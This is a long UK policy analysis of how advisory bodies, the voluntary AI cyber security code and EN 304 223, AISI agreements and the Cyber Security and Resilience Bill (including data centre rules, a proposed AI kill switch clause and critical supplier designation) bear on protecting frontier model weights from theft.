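Parliament hasn't given AI developers a security duty like the one it gave telecoms companies, so the state mostly has to persuade them to protect their models. The NPSA advises on personnel and physical security, the NCSC advises on cyber security, and AISI works with developers on testing and research.

### NPSA's wider remit

The government set up the NPSA on 13 March 2023 to replace the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure. It gave the new body a broader remit because threats to Britain now extended "far beyond critical national infrastructure", according to the Home Office's *National Protective Security Authority begins work* (2023). The NPSA would also advise universities, events venues and technology start-ups. The year before, MI5 had warned businesses about Chinese espionage, including theft of intellectual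 property and deceptive approaches on professional networking sites.

A frontier developer can therefore ask NPSA for help without belonging to a CNI sector, which weakens one argument for adding AI to the list of CNI sectors. Listing might still give a developer higher priority, but NPSA's advice is now meant for companies of its kind whether or not AI is listed.

### Secure Innovation

NPSA's main offer to technology companies is Secure Innovation, a campaign it runs with the NCSC. NPSA's *Secure Innovation* web page explains that the campaign is shared by the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This should help a developer with offices in London and San Francisco, because British and American security services are promoting the same campaign.

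NPSA's *Secure Innovation* (2023) is a booklet for founders and leaders of start-ups. It recommends inexpensive measures they can take "from day one" to protect their products, choose their partners and stay secure as they grow. techUK's *National Protective Security Authority and Secure Innovation* describes separate guidance on background checks, travel and risk scenarios, and an online tool that produces an action plan for each company. *Guidance*, from the government-backed investment fund NSSIF, refers start-ups to NPSA for advice on insider threats and physical security.

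Most of these subjects matter to an AI laboratory. A researcher who flies to a conference could take a laptop that has never had access to model weights. Visitors to the public exhibition space in Google's King's Cross building should not be able to reach the research floors. MI5's *Protective security* describes NPSA's *Think Before You Link* app, which helps people recognise and report suspicious profiles. A researcher can use it when a stranger offers her generous fees for "consultancy".

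NPSA's *Secure Innovation for investors* advises investors on checks to make before an investment and on supporting the company's security afterwards. Investors also matter to a laboratory's own security, because a hostile state could use an investment to ask for technical information that it would otherwise have to steal.

The campaign's booklet is written for founders, so it suits a new laboratory with 40 researchers and few sales better than it suits Google or OpenAI. A laboratory that small may be exempt from the NIS Regulations. The government has offered to pay part of the cost of security reviews for up to 500 early-stage companies in a year, and such a review could be the only time anyone outside the laboratory examines how it protects its model.

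### NPSA's guidance on AI

NPSA's public guidance on AI contains little about protecting frontier models. NPSA's *Artificial Intelligence and Protective Security*, last updated on 17 June 2025, is mainly for organisations that use AI in their own security work or face attackers who use it. It does not discuss model weights or frontier developers.

Parts of the advice are still useful to AI companies. NPSA points out that AI systems need people to develop, configure and maintain them, so a company has to manage the risk from insiders. It recommends monitoring tools that learn the normal activity on a company's computers and flag anything unusual. These tools would presumably flag a researcher who suddenly downloaded hundreds of gigabytes at night, but they might miss one who copied a little each day.

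NPSA also advises thorough pre-employment screening, which an employer can do without the sponsor that formal vetting requires. A false applicant can use generative AI to write a convincing CV, forge documents and answer questions during a remote interview. A foreign intelligence service could even use a laboratory's own chatbot to get its candidate hired there.

The NPSA may well give the large developers more specific advice in private, and it would have good reasons not to publish how a spy might get into a particular laboratory. The public page instead recommends that companies building AI follow a government code of practice, which the NCSC helped to develop.

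### From the 2023 guidelines to a European standard

The code began as 20 pages of international guidelines for developing AI securely, which the NCSC and its American counterpart published on 27 November 2023. Eighteen countries, including the whole G7, agreed to them, according to The Record's *AI systems ‘subject to new types of vulnerabilities’* (2023). Under the guidelines, companies should take responsibility for their customers' security and make security a priority for their leaders.

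DSIT then based a voluntary code on the guidelines, according to its *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The UK government's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports that DSIT's 2024 consultation received 123 responses and that 80% supported the voluntary approach. The final code appeared on 31 January 2025 with an implementation guide. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) says that a security architect from the software company Kainos wrote the guide and that DSIT and NCSC officials reviewed each draft.

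DSIT also took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards, according to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). These deadlines apply to standards bodies and do not oblige any AI company to follow the standard.

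The government promised to update its code to match the ETSI standard. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* still described this as a future step. The update should make little difference to the theft of weights, because the code and the standard contain the same sentence on protecting them.

Liz Lloyd, now the cyber minister, cited the standard when a peer asked in February 2026 about legislation against AI-related cyber threats. In her answer, published on Parallel Parliament, she said it "sets minimum-security requirements" for AI models and systems.

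EN 304 223 is voluntary, but it applies to any business that creates or adapts an AI model, which it calls a "Developer", whether or not the business has customers. It therefore covers a start-up with a valuable unreleased model and a research company that works only for its parent group. The NIS Regulations probably cover neither. The standard is not designed for academics who build systems purely for research and will never deploy them.

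### What the standard requires for model weights

Only one provision of the main development requirements mentions model weights. ETSI requires the developer to put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential. Several broader provisions are also relevant to theft. The table combines EN 304 223 with the logging and testing provisions in AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), an unofficial copy of the British code.

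| Control | What the developer or operator has to do | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | Keep a comprehensive list of assets and how they connect | How often to check for unrecorded copies of the weights |
| Access control | Review who has access and identify "appropriate measures" to secure models | Who may read or download the weights |
| Separate environments | Develop and tune models in dedicated environments, with no more access than each task needs | How to isolate those environments from other networks |
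| API limits | Limit attacks through the API, for example by capping the rate of requests | Where to set the cap |
| Logging | Record system and user actions | How long to keep the records |
| Testing | Assess the security of models before release | Whether to use outside testers, which the code only recommends |

In ETSI documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI doesn't allow its drafters to write "must". Even a requirement binds only a company that wants to claim it meets the standard, or that has promised a customer it will.

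The inventory is probably the most useful of these controls, since a company can't protect copies of its weights that it has forgotten about. But a developer could keep a perfect inventory and still let 300 researchers download every item listed. The access provision requires a developer to review its controls and identify suitable measures, but it doesn't limit how many people can have access.

The requirement for separate environments is more concrete, although its stated purpose is mainly to contain non-public training data. It would help protect a model during training, but once the developer releases the model, it has to copy the weights out of that environment to the servers that answer customers' requests.

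The British code's logging requirement applies to "System Operators", the organisations that deploy or maintain a model. A developer that runs its own API is also a system operator, so it has to log what happens there. A laboratory that has only trained a model could argue that it doesn't operate one yet and so is not covered. It would still have to keep an audit trail covering the management of its models, but that trail need not show which employee opened a file. The code recommends, rather than requires, that operators analyse their logs and, unlike the telecoms regulations, it sets no minimum period for keeping them.

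### Testing the standard against a state

How much protection is "proportionate" depends on which losses the company counts. Under the standard, system operators should choose their controls partly by cost, in line with their "corporate risk tolerance". A developer's tolerance will mostly reflect its own losses, not the harm a thief might later do to others.

A foreign intelligence service also has methods that ordinary criminals rarely use. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, compromising a supplier and an armed break-in. "Security Level 5", a term from a scale devised at the American research institute RAND, means security that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. RAND warned in its report that protecting increasingly capable models would take heavy investment, starting immediately.

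Suppose a foreign intelligence service bribes an administrator who needs access to the model weights for his job. He could copy them even if the developer has a complete inventory, has reviewed its access controls, keeps its environments separate and logs everything on its servers. The developer may learn of the theft afterwards if someone reads the logs. Requiring a second person to approve each download or capping how fast data can leave the servers would make the theft harder, but the standard specifies neither.

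A developer that took the word "proportionate" seriously would probably add both, but the standard contains no figure or test for deciding when a developer has done enough. That is understandable, because the baseline has to suit a small company's customer service chatbot as well as Gemini.

Companies' current defences do not look adequate either. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a 2026 American policy paper, says that most frontier companies' security leaves them vulnerable to adversaries. The paper argues for government action and covers the industry as a whole, so it is not evidence about any one developer's London office.

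The government is meanwhile looking for better methods. In January 2026 the UK government described a joint research programme by DSIT, AISI and the NCSC to protect model weights and other sensitive assets. This is the most direct official British work on the problem, and it goes well beyond the standard. The programme may study:

- hardware that protects the weights even while a chip is using them
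- controls on what can pass between a trusted network and a less trusted one
- ways to stop anyone copying weights without permission, and to check that a server is running the approved version
- monitoring of the very fast links between AI chips, to detect data leaving the system

Officials asked companies and academics how mature these technologies were, what they would cost and how much they would slow a model down. They planned to use the answers to design pilots. So far, the programme is more useful for identifying missing defences than for guiding developers on what to do now. It is also unclear which department leads the work, because DSIT was abolished six months later.

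### AISI and the government's agreements with developers

AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Most of its work with developers concerns what their models can do. In the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, ministers said that AISI's testing gives the government an "independently verified" assessment of capabilities.

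Testing what a model can do is different from checking whether its developer can keep it secure. A developer could be storing a model's weights on a badly protected server while AISI establishes that the model can break into a simulated bank. AISI's findings could still help the NCSC and NPSA decide which developers most need their attention, because a model that is very good at hacking is a more attractive target.

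Developers' cooperation with the government rests partly on written agreements. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, published on 11 December 2025, records a shared commitment to "secure, responsible AI development". But DSIT (2025) stated in the accompanying press notice that the memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding. Even if it included a detailed promise to protect the Gemini weights, that promise would therefore be unenforceable.

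"Security" can mean protecting the public from a dangerous model or protecting the model from theft, and most of the publicity is about the first. A separate memorandum between Google DeepMind and AISI covers "foundational security and safety research" (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). ITPro's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to boost AI research* reports that the company will give AISI access to its proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the two will publish joint findings.

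This access creates a small security risk. If AISI's researchers can do more with a model than an ordinary customer can, a foreign intelligence service has a reason to target their accounts too. The risk would be much greater if AISI held a copy of the weights, but "access" could mean only a special connection to the company's servers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a memorandum with the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, in July 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), it focused on realising AI's economic and social benefits. Anthropic signed one in February 2025, though that date is best confirmed in the official text. A general reference to security in these agreements could mean only testing, so anyone relying on them should look for a specific commitment on model weights. DSIT, which signed for the government, no longer exists, so the agreements' practical value now depends on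 how much its successors want to use them.

### What is known about take-up

There appear to be no published figures on how many AI developers follow the code or EN 304 223. DSIT's page for the code doesn't list any companies that have adopted it. The 123 consultation responses indicate organisations' interest in the proposal, and 500 is the maximum number of subsidised reviews on offer, so neither figure measures how many companies changed their security.

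A developer could fairly easily prove that it met the standard. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess an AI system against the standard, and the developer could hire an assessor and publish the result. But it could also keep a bad result to itself or never commission an assessment. Some developers probably exceed the baseline without mentioning the British code.

The NCSC's advice carries more weight with companies that already have a regulator. In 2026 the NCSC published guidance for network defenders on the software vulnerabilities that frontier models can find. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* summarises one recommendation as running such a model in a controlled environment and limiting what it can access. Ofcom then wrote to the operators of essential services it regulates, saying it expected them to follow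 the NCSC's advice. An operator that ignored the letter would have to explain why to a regulator that can fine it. No equivalent regulator asks the developers of these models how they protect the weights.

### The arguments for and against advice

One argument for advice is that it can be issued quickly. The NCSC noticed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks after September 2026 and had published guidance on them by November, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The Bill was then a year old and still before Parliament. But formal documents take longer, even when they are voluntary. More than two years passed between the 2023 guidelines and the adoption of EN 304 223, long enough for developers to replace their best models several times.

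A better argument against letting NPSA fine laboratories is that they might trust it less. A laboratory that suspects one of its researchers of passing secrets to another government, but has little proof, can now talk to NPSA early, when help is most useful. If NPSA could also fine the laboratory for hiring him, the laboratory's lawyers might advise it to wait until it was sure.

Advisers inside the intelligence agencies may also know things that consultants don't. MI5 might know, for example, that a recruitment firm contacting a laboratory's London researchers is a front for a foreign service. MI5 may not be able to tell the laboratory how it knows, particularly if nobody there has a security clearance, but a warning to avoid the firm is still valuable.

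The argument against relying on advice is that the companies that most need it may be the least likely to ask. A laboratory hurrying to release a model can decide that removing download rights would slow its researchers too much, and NPSA can't overrule it. NPSA also can't inspect the laboratory to check whether it followed advice it had accepted, so it relies on what the company chooses to disclose.

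These conversations are useful because they are secret, but the secrecy also makes them hard for outsiders to judge. An MP who asks whether London's AI labs protect their model weights is unlikely to get a meaningful answer, because the government has no public record to cite and would not want to reveal weaknesses. A developer could mention its "close work with the NCSC" in a press release after rejecting most of the NCSC's advice.

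EN 304 223 could still gain some legal force. A government department could write it into a contract. The NIS Regulations also require digital service providers to take account of international standards, so if a model API is a cloud service, the Information Commissioner could use EN 304 223 to judge whether the provider's security was adequate. The Commissioner would then have to decide what "proportionate protections" means for a model that a foreign intelligence service wants to steal.

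## Data centres as critical infrastructure from 2024

The government added data centres to its list of critical national infrastructure in September 2024, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate the companies that operate them. The company that runs a frontier developer's data centre may therefore soon have binding legal duties, while the developer itself can still decline the NCSC's advice. The Bill would mainly protect the building and the systems that keep it working, so a developer could keep its weights in a regulated data centre without any regulator having a say in which of the developer's staff can copy them.

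### The September 2024 listing

Slaughter and May's *Designating UK Data Centres as Critical National Infrastructure* says a government consultation in late 2023 considered CNI status for parts of the industry. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, justified the later designation mainly by how much depends on data centres, from NHS records to the photos on people's phones. The UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals* cited the CrowdStrike failure of summer 2024, which disrupted software at 60% of GP practices. This was an odd example, because the failure was caused by a faulty update to security software, not a fault at a data centre.

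Kyle also wanted the designation to attract investment. On the same day he welcomed a company's plan to spend £3.75 billion on a data centre in Hertfordshire, and the government hoped CNI status would reassure other firms thinking of building in Britain.

The government promised a team of senior officials to watch for threats to the industry, priority access to the NCSC and other security agencies, and help from the emergency services in a crisis. If attackers hit a data centre that held NHS records, the government would act to limit the effect on appointments and operations. Priority access to the NCSC would help a data centre that found an intruder near a developer's servers, but the rest of the package deals with interruptions rather than theft.

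The listing also covers cloud operators that use data centres, and the announcement named Google as one of them. Any British systems that run Gemini for Google's cloud customers are therefore probably in a listed sector already. But the listing imposed no duties on Google or anyone else. More than a year later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in its explanatory notes to the Bill that data centres were still not subject to any minimum cyber security or resilience requirements.

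### What the Bill would add

Clause 4 of the Bill would make data infrastructure a sector under the NIS Regulations and a "data centre service" an essential service, like supplying electricity. Broadly, this service means providing a structure that houses computing equipment, and the supporting infrastructure, such as power and cooling. The exact definition needs checking in the final text, where it should appear in paragraph 11 of Schedule 2 to the Regulations.

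The Bill as introduced has two thresholds, which also need confirming in the final text. Both use the "rated IT load", the maximum electrical power available to the computing equipment:

- 1 megawatt for a data centre that serves other organisations
- 10 megawatts for one that a company owns or manages solely to provide IT services for its own undertaking, which the Bill calls an "enterprise basis"

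An operator above the relevant threshold would have to take appropriate and proportionate measures to secure the systems its service relies on, report serious incidents and, as Mondaq explains, tell customers likely to suffer from one. Clause 13 would make operators give their regulators details such as names and addresses, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026). Ofcom would then know where the large data centres are, though not necessarily which hold frontier models.

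Ofcom and the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology would jointly regulate the sector. Burnham has abolished DSIT, so the Secretary of State's role has presumably passed to the digital and culture secretary.

The Bill would exempt data centre services that MI5, MI6 or GCHQ provide, and commercial services provided on the government's behalf that handle SECRET or TOP SECRET information. If a developer's SECRET network were in an exempt data centre, its protection would come from the contract rather than from Ofcom.

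A data centre's capacity in megawatts is a poor guide to whether its contents are worth stealing. According to Hansard, Narayan told MPs that the government used capacity as a proxy for how essential a data centre is. This is sensible for outages, since a bigger site usually serves more people. But a rack of current AI chips, which draws very roughly 130 kilowatts, has enough memory to hold a model with a trillion weights. A laboratory with its own 9-megawatt site could run about 70 of these racks and stay below the enterprise threshold.

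Ofcom might still be able to regulate that laboratory. The Bill would make running a data centre a listed service, so Ofcom could use regulators' existing power to designate a company below the threshold if an incident there would be disruptive enough. Narayan mentioned a second route, through the Bill's rules on critical suppliers. Baroness Kidron proposed a third in an amendment that would have covered a data centre of any size if an incident there was likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. The first and third routes depend on disruption or its wider effects, so they suit a hospital's small data centre much better than a laboratory where the only problem is theft.

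### A developer that rents space

If a developer rents part of a 20-megawatt data centre in Slough and installs its own servers there, the landlord has the duty under these provisions because it provides the data centre service. The developer is a customer, so renting the space gives it no duty under them.

The landlord must secure the systems that run the building, including the electronic locks, cameras, power and cooling controls, and the landlord's part of the network. This gives the weights some protection, because an intruder who hacked the locks could let an accomplice in to steal a drive from the developer's racks.

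But a spy who logs in to the developer's servers with a researcher's stolen password doesn't need to defeat the landlord's systems. The landlord probably has no access to those servers, and the developer would not want it to have any. A lawyer could argue that the landlord has a wider duty, because the explanatory notes mention the data that data centres house and the risk to national security if someone compromises a data centre. The narrower reading is more natural, because a landlord that had to secure its tenants' servers would need control over them, and every tenant would then have to worry about one more company with that control.

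The duty to tell customers about incidents could be quite useful to the developer. If the developer learns of a break-in at the data centre, it can check its drives and change its passwords, even if the operator doesn't know what was on the drives.

Many developers rent the chips as well as the space. In that case the cloud company that owns the servers may have its own duty as a digital service provider, while the landlord remains responsible for the building.

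### A group that runs its own site

Suppose a Google company owns and runs a 60-megawatt data centre in Britain for Google's search engine, its cloud customers and Gemini. The site is above both thresholds, so that company has the duty, not DeepMind Technologies, even if DeepMind's researchers designed Gemini.

For a smaller site, the group's structure could determine whether any duty applies. A company that trains its own models in its own 5-megawatt data centre is below the enterprise threshold. If one company owns the building and another trains the models, the data centre arguably serves another company's undertaking, and the 1-megawatt threshold would apply. It is also unclear whether using a data centre to run its owner's cloud service for outside customers counts as enterprise use.

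An operator that owns both the building and the servers doesn't obviously have a wider duty, because the essential service is still providing a building with power and cooling. But Ofcom would have a better argument for looking at the servers, since there is no tenant whose privacy it has to respect. If the same administrator account gives access to the cooling controls and the servers that hold the model weights, the operator has to secure that account even if its duty doesn't cover the servers.

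The table shows who would probably have a duty to secure each part of the two sites.

| What needs protecting | Developer rents space | Group runs its own site |
|---|---|---|
| Locks, power, cooling and the building's network | The landlord | The group company that runs the site |
| Servers that answer British customers' requests | The company that sells the model API, if an API is a cloud service | The group company that sells the cloud service |
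| Servers that train an unreleased model | Nobody, unless a cloud company owns them | Probably nobody |

### Where the computing is

Developers publish little about where particular models run, but they do announce data centre projects. Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire in September 2025. That month OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a project with the British company Nscale and the chip maker Nvidia, which was to begin with up to 8,000 chips and might grow to 31,000. Anthropic has relied heavily on Amazon's and Google's clouds, so any copies of its models in Britain are probably in a cloud company's data centre. These details are worth checking against the companies' own announcements, particularly for Stargate UK, because projects of this kind are often delayed or scaled back.

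The first 8,000 chips of Stargate UK would need about 14 megawatts, so the building's operator would easily meet the 1-megawatt threshold. OpenAI would have no data centre duty if it only rented the computing capacity. DeepMind's British company used far too little energy in 2024 for its offices to contain a 10-megawatt data centre.

Developers have good reasons to train models in one place and serve customers from another. A data centre near London can serve British customers slightly faster, but training can happen wherever there is enough cheap electricity, and much of the largest capacity is in the United States. The Bill covers foreign companies that run data centres in Britain, but it does not appear to cover data centres abroad, even if British researchers use them.

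If a developer trains its next model in Iowa and later copies it to Hertfordshire to serve customers, the Bill's data centre rules would protect only the Hertfordshire building. The model would already have spent months on servers outside those rules, when a rival state would most want it. If more training moved to Britain, more of it would take place in regulated buildings, but the landlord's duty would still cover only the systems that run the building.

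### The proposed kill switch

Some MPs wanted to use the Bill's control over data centres to reach the AI systems inside them. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled new clause 12, which would have allowed ministers to take powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed the clause. The group also drafted a separate bill, which Sobel introduced, to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

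The clause, in UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026), would not have created the power itself. It would have let ministers create it by regulations. They could then have ordered a shutdown only if they had reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- there was a security or operational compromise of relevant computer systems
- an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre had caused it or contributed to it
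- it posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life

In the clause, "used or deployed" meant available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services, which an unreleased model is not. The compromise also had to exist already. The wording therefore doesn't support the claim by Control AI's founder, Andrea Miotti, that the clause would also help if someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil, reported in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Sobel made much the same unsupported claim in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), adding that the government could act on sufficient evidence that things would go wrong.

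Operators of data centres used for AI would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. Failing to meet these requirements would have been an offence. If a minister reasonably believed that someone was committing the offence or might be about to, the government could have closed the premises or turned off the systems itself.

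Sobel told MPs that any operator served with a direction would have an immediate right to go to the High Court, which could cancel or vary the direction or award compensation (Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2026)). But the clause gave that right only against the enforcement powers, such as closing premises, and not against the original order to shut down. An operator could presumably have challenged that order by judicial review, but without the clause's express provision for compensation. The minister would also have had to report to Parliament within seven days of giving a direction.

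Sobel argued that ministers need a last-resort power they can use quickly in a catastrophic emergency, and that the decision to shut down a data centre should belong to someone who puts national security and the public interest first. He compared the clause to the emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. He expected the cost to be minimal because only a handful of data centres would need new equipment, though he gave no figures. A remote shutdown system would be a tempting target, since an attacker who gained control of it could cut off services to every other customer in the building.

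The clause would have done very little about stolen weights. A theft would not meet the second condition unless an AI system had helped to carry it out. Even then, turning off the data centre would stop only copying still under way, and the thief could keep running a finished copy on computers abroad.

The government had not endorsed the proposal when Computer Weekly reported on it. In a separate exchange published by Westminster Brief, a minister said that the cyber risks to data centres were a major reason for including them in the Bill, and that the government would keep the matter under review. The minister was not replying to new clause 12, and the place to look for a reply is the minister's closing speech on 16 June 2026. Sobel did not push the clause to a vote that day. Hansard records that MPs voted on three other proposals and rejected them all before the Bill passed its third reading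 without a division.

Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron revived the idea of a shutdown clause in the Lords in August. Their version put duties on "AI providers" that deploy systems on a substantial scale, as well as on data centre operators, with up to two years in prison for breaching them. On its face, it could have covered a developer that served British customers entirely from servers in Oregon, although a minister who ordered those servers to shut down would have needed the developer's cooperation or American help. The AI agent clause that the Lords agreed in October is a different measure, and the official record should show what happened to the shutdown clause.

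## The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as the Commons passed it

Besides its data centre rules, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create three new ways to regulate a frontier developer. The developer might count as a managed service provider, a regulator might designate it as a critical supplier, or ministers might make regulations that cover AI development. A minister could also give national security directions to a company regulated in any of these ways.

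### Why the government wanted a new law

The government's 2020 review of the NIS Regulations found that companies were improving their security too slowly. Its 2022 review found problems with the range of companies covered and with how few incidents they reported. Regulators received 13 reports in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although the press covered several serious incidents in that period.

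One gap in the 2018 rules is that they do not regulate companies for managing other organisations' IT, although such a company may have access to many customers' systems. In 2024 attackers broke into one such company, a contractor that handled payroll for the Ministry of Defence, and exposed the records of more than 270,000 serving personnel, reservists and veterans.

Ministers made the Regulations under the European Communities Act 1972 and lost the power to amend them that way when Britain left the EU. In *Futureproofing* (2025), a factsheet on the Bill, the UK government blames this for the law's failure to keep up with new threats and technology. Adding any new kind of company, including AI developers, has since needed an Act of Parliament.

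### From the policy statement to the Lords

The government announced the Bill in July 2024 and published a policy statement on 1 April 2025. Much of the plan came from proposals the previous government had consulted on in 2022. The statement added data centres, companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity demand, and powers to respond to national security threats.

The Bill was introduced in November 2025, and Ian Murray opened the second reading debate for the government on 6 January 2026 (Hansard). A committee began examining the Bill line by line on 3 February. The government reintroduced it in the new session on 14 May, and it completed its Commons stages on 16 June. That day MPs voted 255 to 77 against a clause requiring a strategy on Britain's reliance on foreign technology. The Bill went to the Lords on 17 June.

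The committee amended the Bill, and the government tabled 21 further amendments for 16 June, so the November 2025 wording needs checking against the version the Lords received. MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) mentions an official document that shows how the Bill would change the Regulations. That official document is probably the easiest place to start checking.

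### When running a model counts as managing IT

Under clause 9 of the Bill as introduced, a managed service provider must have a contract for the "ongoing management of information technology systems" for a customer. Management can include support, maintenance, monitoring, administration or "other activities". The provider, or someone acting for it, must also do the work by accessing systems the customer relies on, remotely or on the customer's premises.

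An ordinary model API fails this test because the customer connects to the developer's computers without giving the developer access to the customer's own. The developer also doesn't manage anything for the customer.

A developer that installs a model on a bank's own servers and leaves the bank to run it has only sold software. But if the developer's engineers log in every week to update the model, watch its performance and fix faults, they are maintaining and monitoring one of the bank's IT systems, so the service probably qualifies.

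AI agents are harder to classify because the same product can do different jobs. An agent that installs security updates on a company's servers and resets employees' passwords is managing the company's IT, while one that logs in to an insurer's systems to process claims is using IT, as a claims clerk would. The words "other activities" are broad, but the activities must still amount to managing the systems.

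A developer that sells access to a general-purpose agent could argue that it has supplied a tool that the customer uses to manage its own IT. That argument is fairly convincing when the customer's staff start the agent, choose its permissions and supervise it, but much weaker if the developer has promised in the contract to keep the customer's network running.

Cyber defence is the clearest case of an AI developer providing a managed service. The explanatory notes list threat detection and incident response as managed services. If a developer agreed by contract that its agent would check a hospital's network every night and repair any weaknesses it found, it would be hard to argue that this wasn't a managed service.

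Often an IT contractor will build the agent and pay the developer for each request to the model. The contractor is then the managed service provider, because it has the agreement with the hospital and access to the hospital's systems. It would have to consider risks from the developer's API, on which its service depends, but the developer would have no duty of its own by this route.

Managed service providers would have the same duties as digital service providers, and the same regulator, the Information Commission (the new name for the Information Commissioner's Office). They would have to secure the systems they rely on to provide the service. If an agent ran on a model in the developer's data centre, those systems would include the servers holding the weights. The duty would not cover an unreleased model held elsewhere.

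A developer whose API already counts as a cloud service would therefore gain few new obligations by selling agents. The managed service rules would matter more to a developer that had persuaded the Commission its API was not a cloud service.

The chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy proposed a further duty for managed service providers in amendment 28, recorded in Hansard. It would have stopped a provider from taking on so many customers in one sector that an incident could significantly disrupt the economy or daily life. A developer whose agents administered most hospitals' networks might have had to give up some of those customers. This would have reduced the damage from an outage, but the developer would still have had the same model weights to protect.

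### How a regulator designates a critical supplier

Clause 12 would let regulators bring individual suppliers into the regime. They could do so on these conditions:

- The company supplies goods or services directly to an organisation with duties under the NIS Regulations.
- It relies on network and information systems to make that supply.
- The regulator considers that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt an essential, digital or managed service.
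- The regulator considers that the disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in some part of the UK.

Each sector's regulator would designate suppliers to that sector's operators of essential services, and the Information Commission would designate suppliers to digital and managed service providers. More than one regulator could designate the same company, but they would have to coordinate.

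The regulator would have to consider whether customers could get the goods or services elsewhere after an incident, and how long and widespread the disruption might be. It would also have to consider whether the customer's own duties, or another regulator's supervision of the supplier, would already deal with the risk. Designation would therefore be easier to justify for a model that customers can't readily replace or secure themselves.

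Before designating a developer, the regulator would have to give it written reasons and reasonable time to respond, and consult any other regulator with a relevant connection to it. The regulator would then confirm the decision and its starting date in a second notice. It could revoke the designation if the developer stopped meeting the conditions, and a developer with good grounds to think it no longer met them would have to report this with evidence.

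Schedule 1 covers appeals, which would presumably go to the First-tier Tribunal, as they do under the existing Regulations. Readers can check the Schedule in the final text for who can appeal, on what grounds, and whether the designation takes effect while an appeal is pending.

Clause 20 would let the Commission require information from a company to establish whether it provides a digital or managed service, or to decide whether to designate it. A developer could therefore no longer avoid an information notice by denying that it was regulated. The Commission could send the notice to a foreign company and ask for documents held abroad.

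A company that ignored a notice could also face a large fine. The Bill would set the higher maximum at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For OpenAI, 4% of its reported 2025 revenue would be $520 million.

If a developer were designated as a critical supplier, ministers would still have to set critical suppliers' security and reporting duties in later regulations. In written evidence to MPs, the campaign group PauseAI UK (2026) objected that a regulator could identify a dangerous dependency before the supplier had any baseline duties. The objection is fair, though ministers intend to consult on the regulations before making them. Until the regulations are made, designation would mainly make the supplier answerable to a regulator and liable to receive national security directions.

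### A hospital that depends on one model

If a hospital uses a frontier model to decide which emergency patients to see first, and its staff no longer keep the old process ready, a long outage could delay urgent treatment. Whether anyone could designate the developer depends partly on how the hospital buys the model.

| How the hospital gets the model | The developer's direct customer | Who could designate the developer |
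|---|---|---|
| From the developer's own API | The hospital | The health regulator, unless the API is already a regulated cloud service |
| Through a cloud company | The cloud company | The Information Commission |
| In a tool run by the hospital's IT contractor | The contractor, if it is a regulated managed service provider | The Information Commission |
| In an application from an unregulated software company | The software company | Nobody, on the strength of that sale |

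Smith's warning that a developer could become a critical supplier simply because an energy company used its model goes too far. Only a business that supplies a regulated organisation directly can be a critical supplier, and an energy company might use the model through an unregulated software supplier. Even a direct sale wouldn't be enough without the risk of significant disruption.

However, clause 12 lets a regulator consider disruption to essential services across the supplier's customers, not just at one hospital. If 80 hospitals used the same model, a failure that each could manage alone might still overwhelm the ambulance service when they all diverted patients at once.

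The case for designating an AI developer that supplies an energy company would depend heavily on whether the company could replace the model. If the model only helped forecast the next day's demand, engineers might return to an older forecasting program within an hour. If the company had built its control room procedures around the model's behaviour, testing a replacement could take months, which would make designation easier to justify.

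Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, reminded MPs in June that the United States had withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Losing access that way would disrupt a hospital as much as a hack would. But a US government order is probably not an "incident" affecting the developer's systems, so it fits the designation test poorly.

Theft also fits the test for designation poorly, because the hospital's model would go on working. A regulator would have to designate the developer because of a possible outage or tampering, and hope that later regulations also covered confidentiality. The Bill allows regulations on anything that compromises the confidentiality of data in the relevant systems.

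The Bill sets no minimum size for critical suppliers. A start-up with 40 staff that was too small to count as a digital service provider could still be designated as a critical supplier if hospitals depended on its model. A large developer whose API is a cloud service could not be designated for that API, because the Bill prevents designation for a service that already makes a company a regulated digital service provider.

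### What it would take to add AI development

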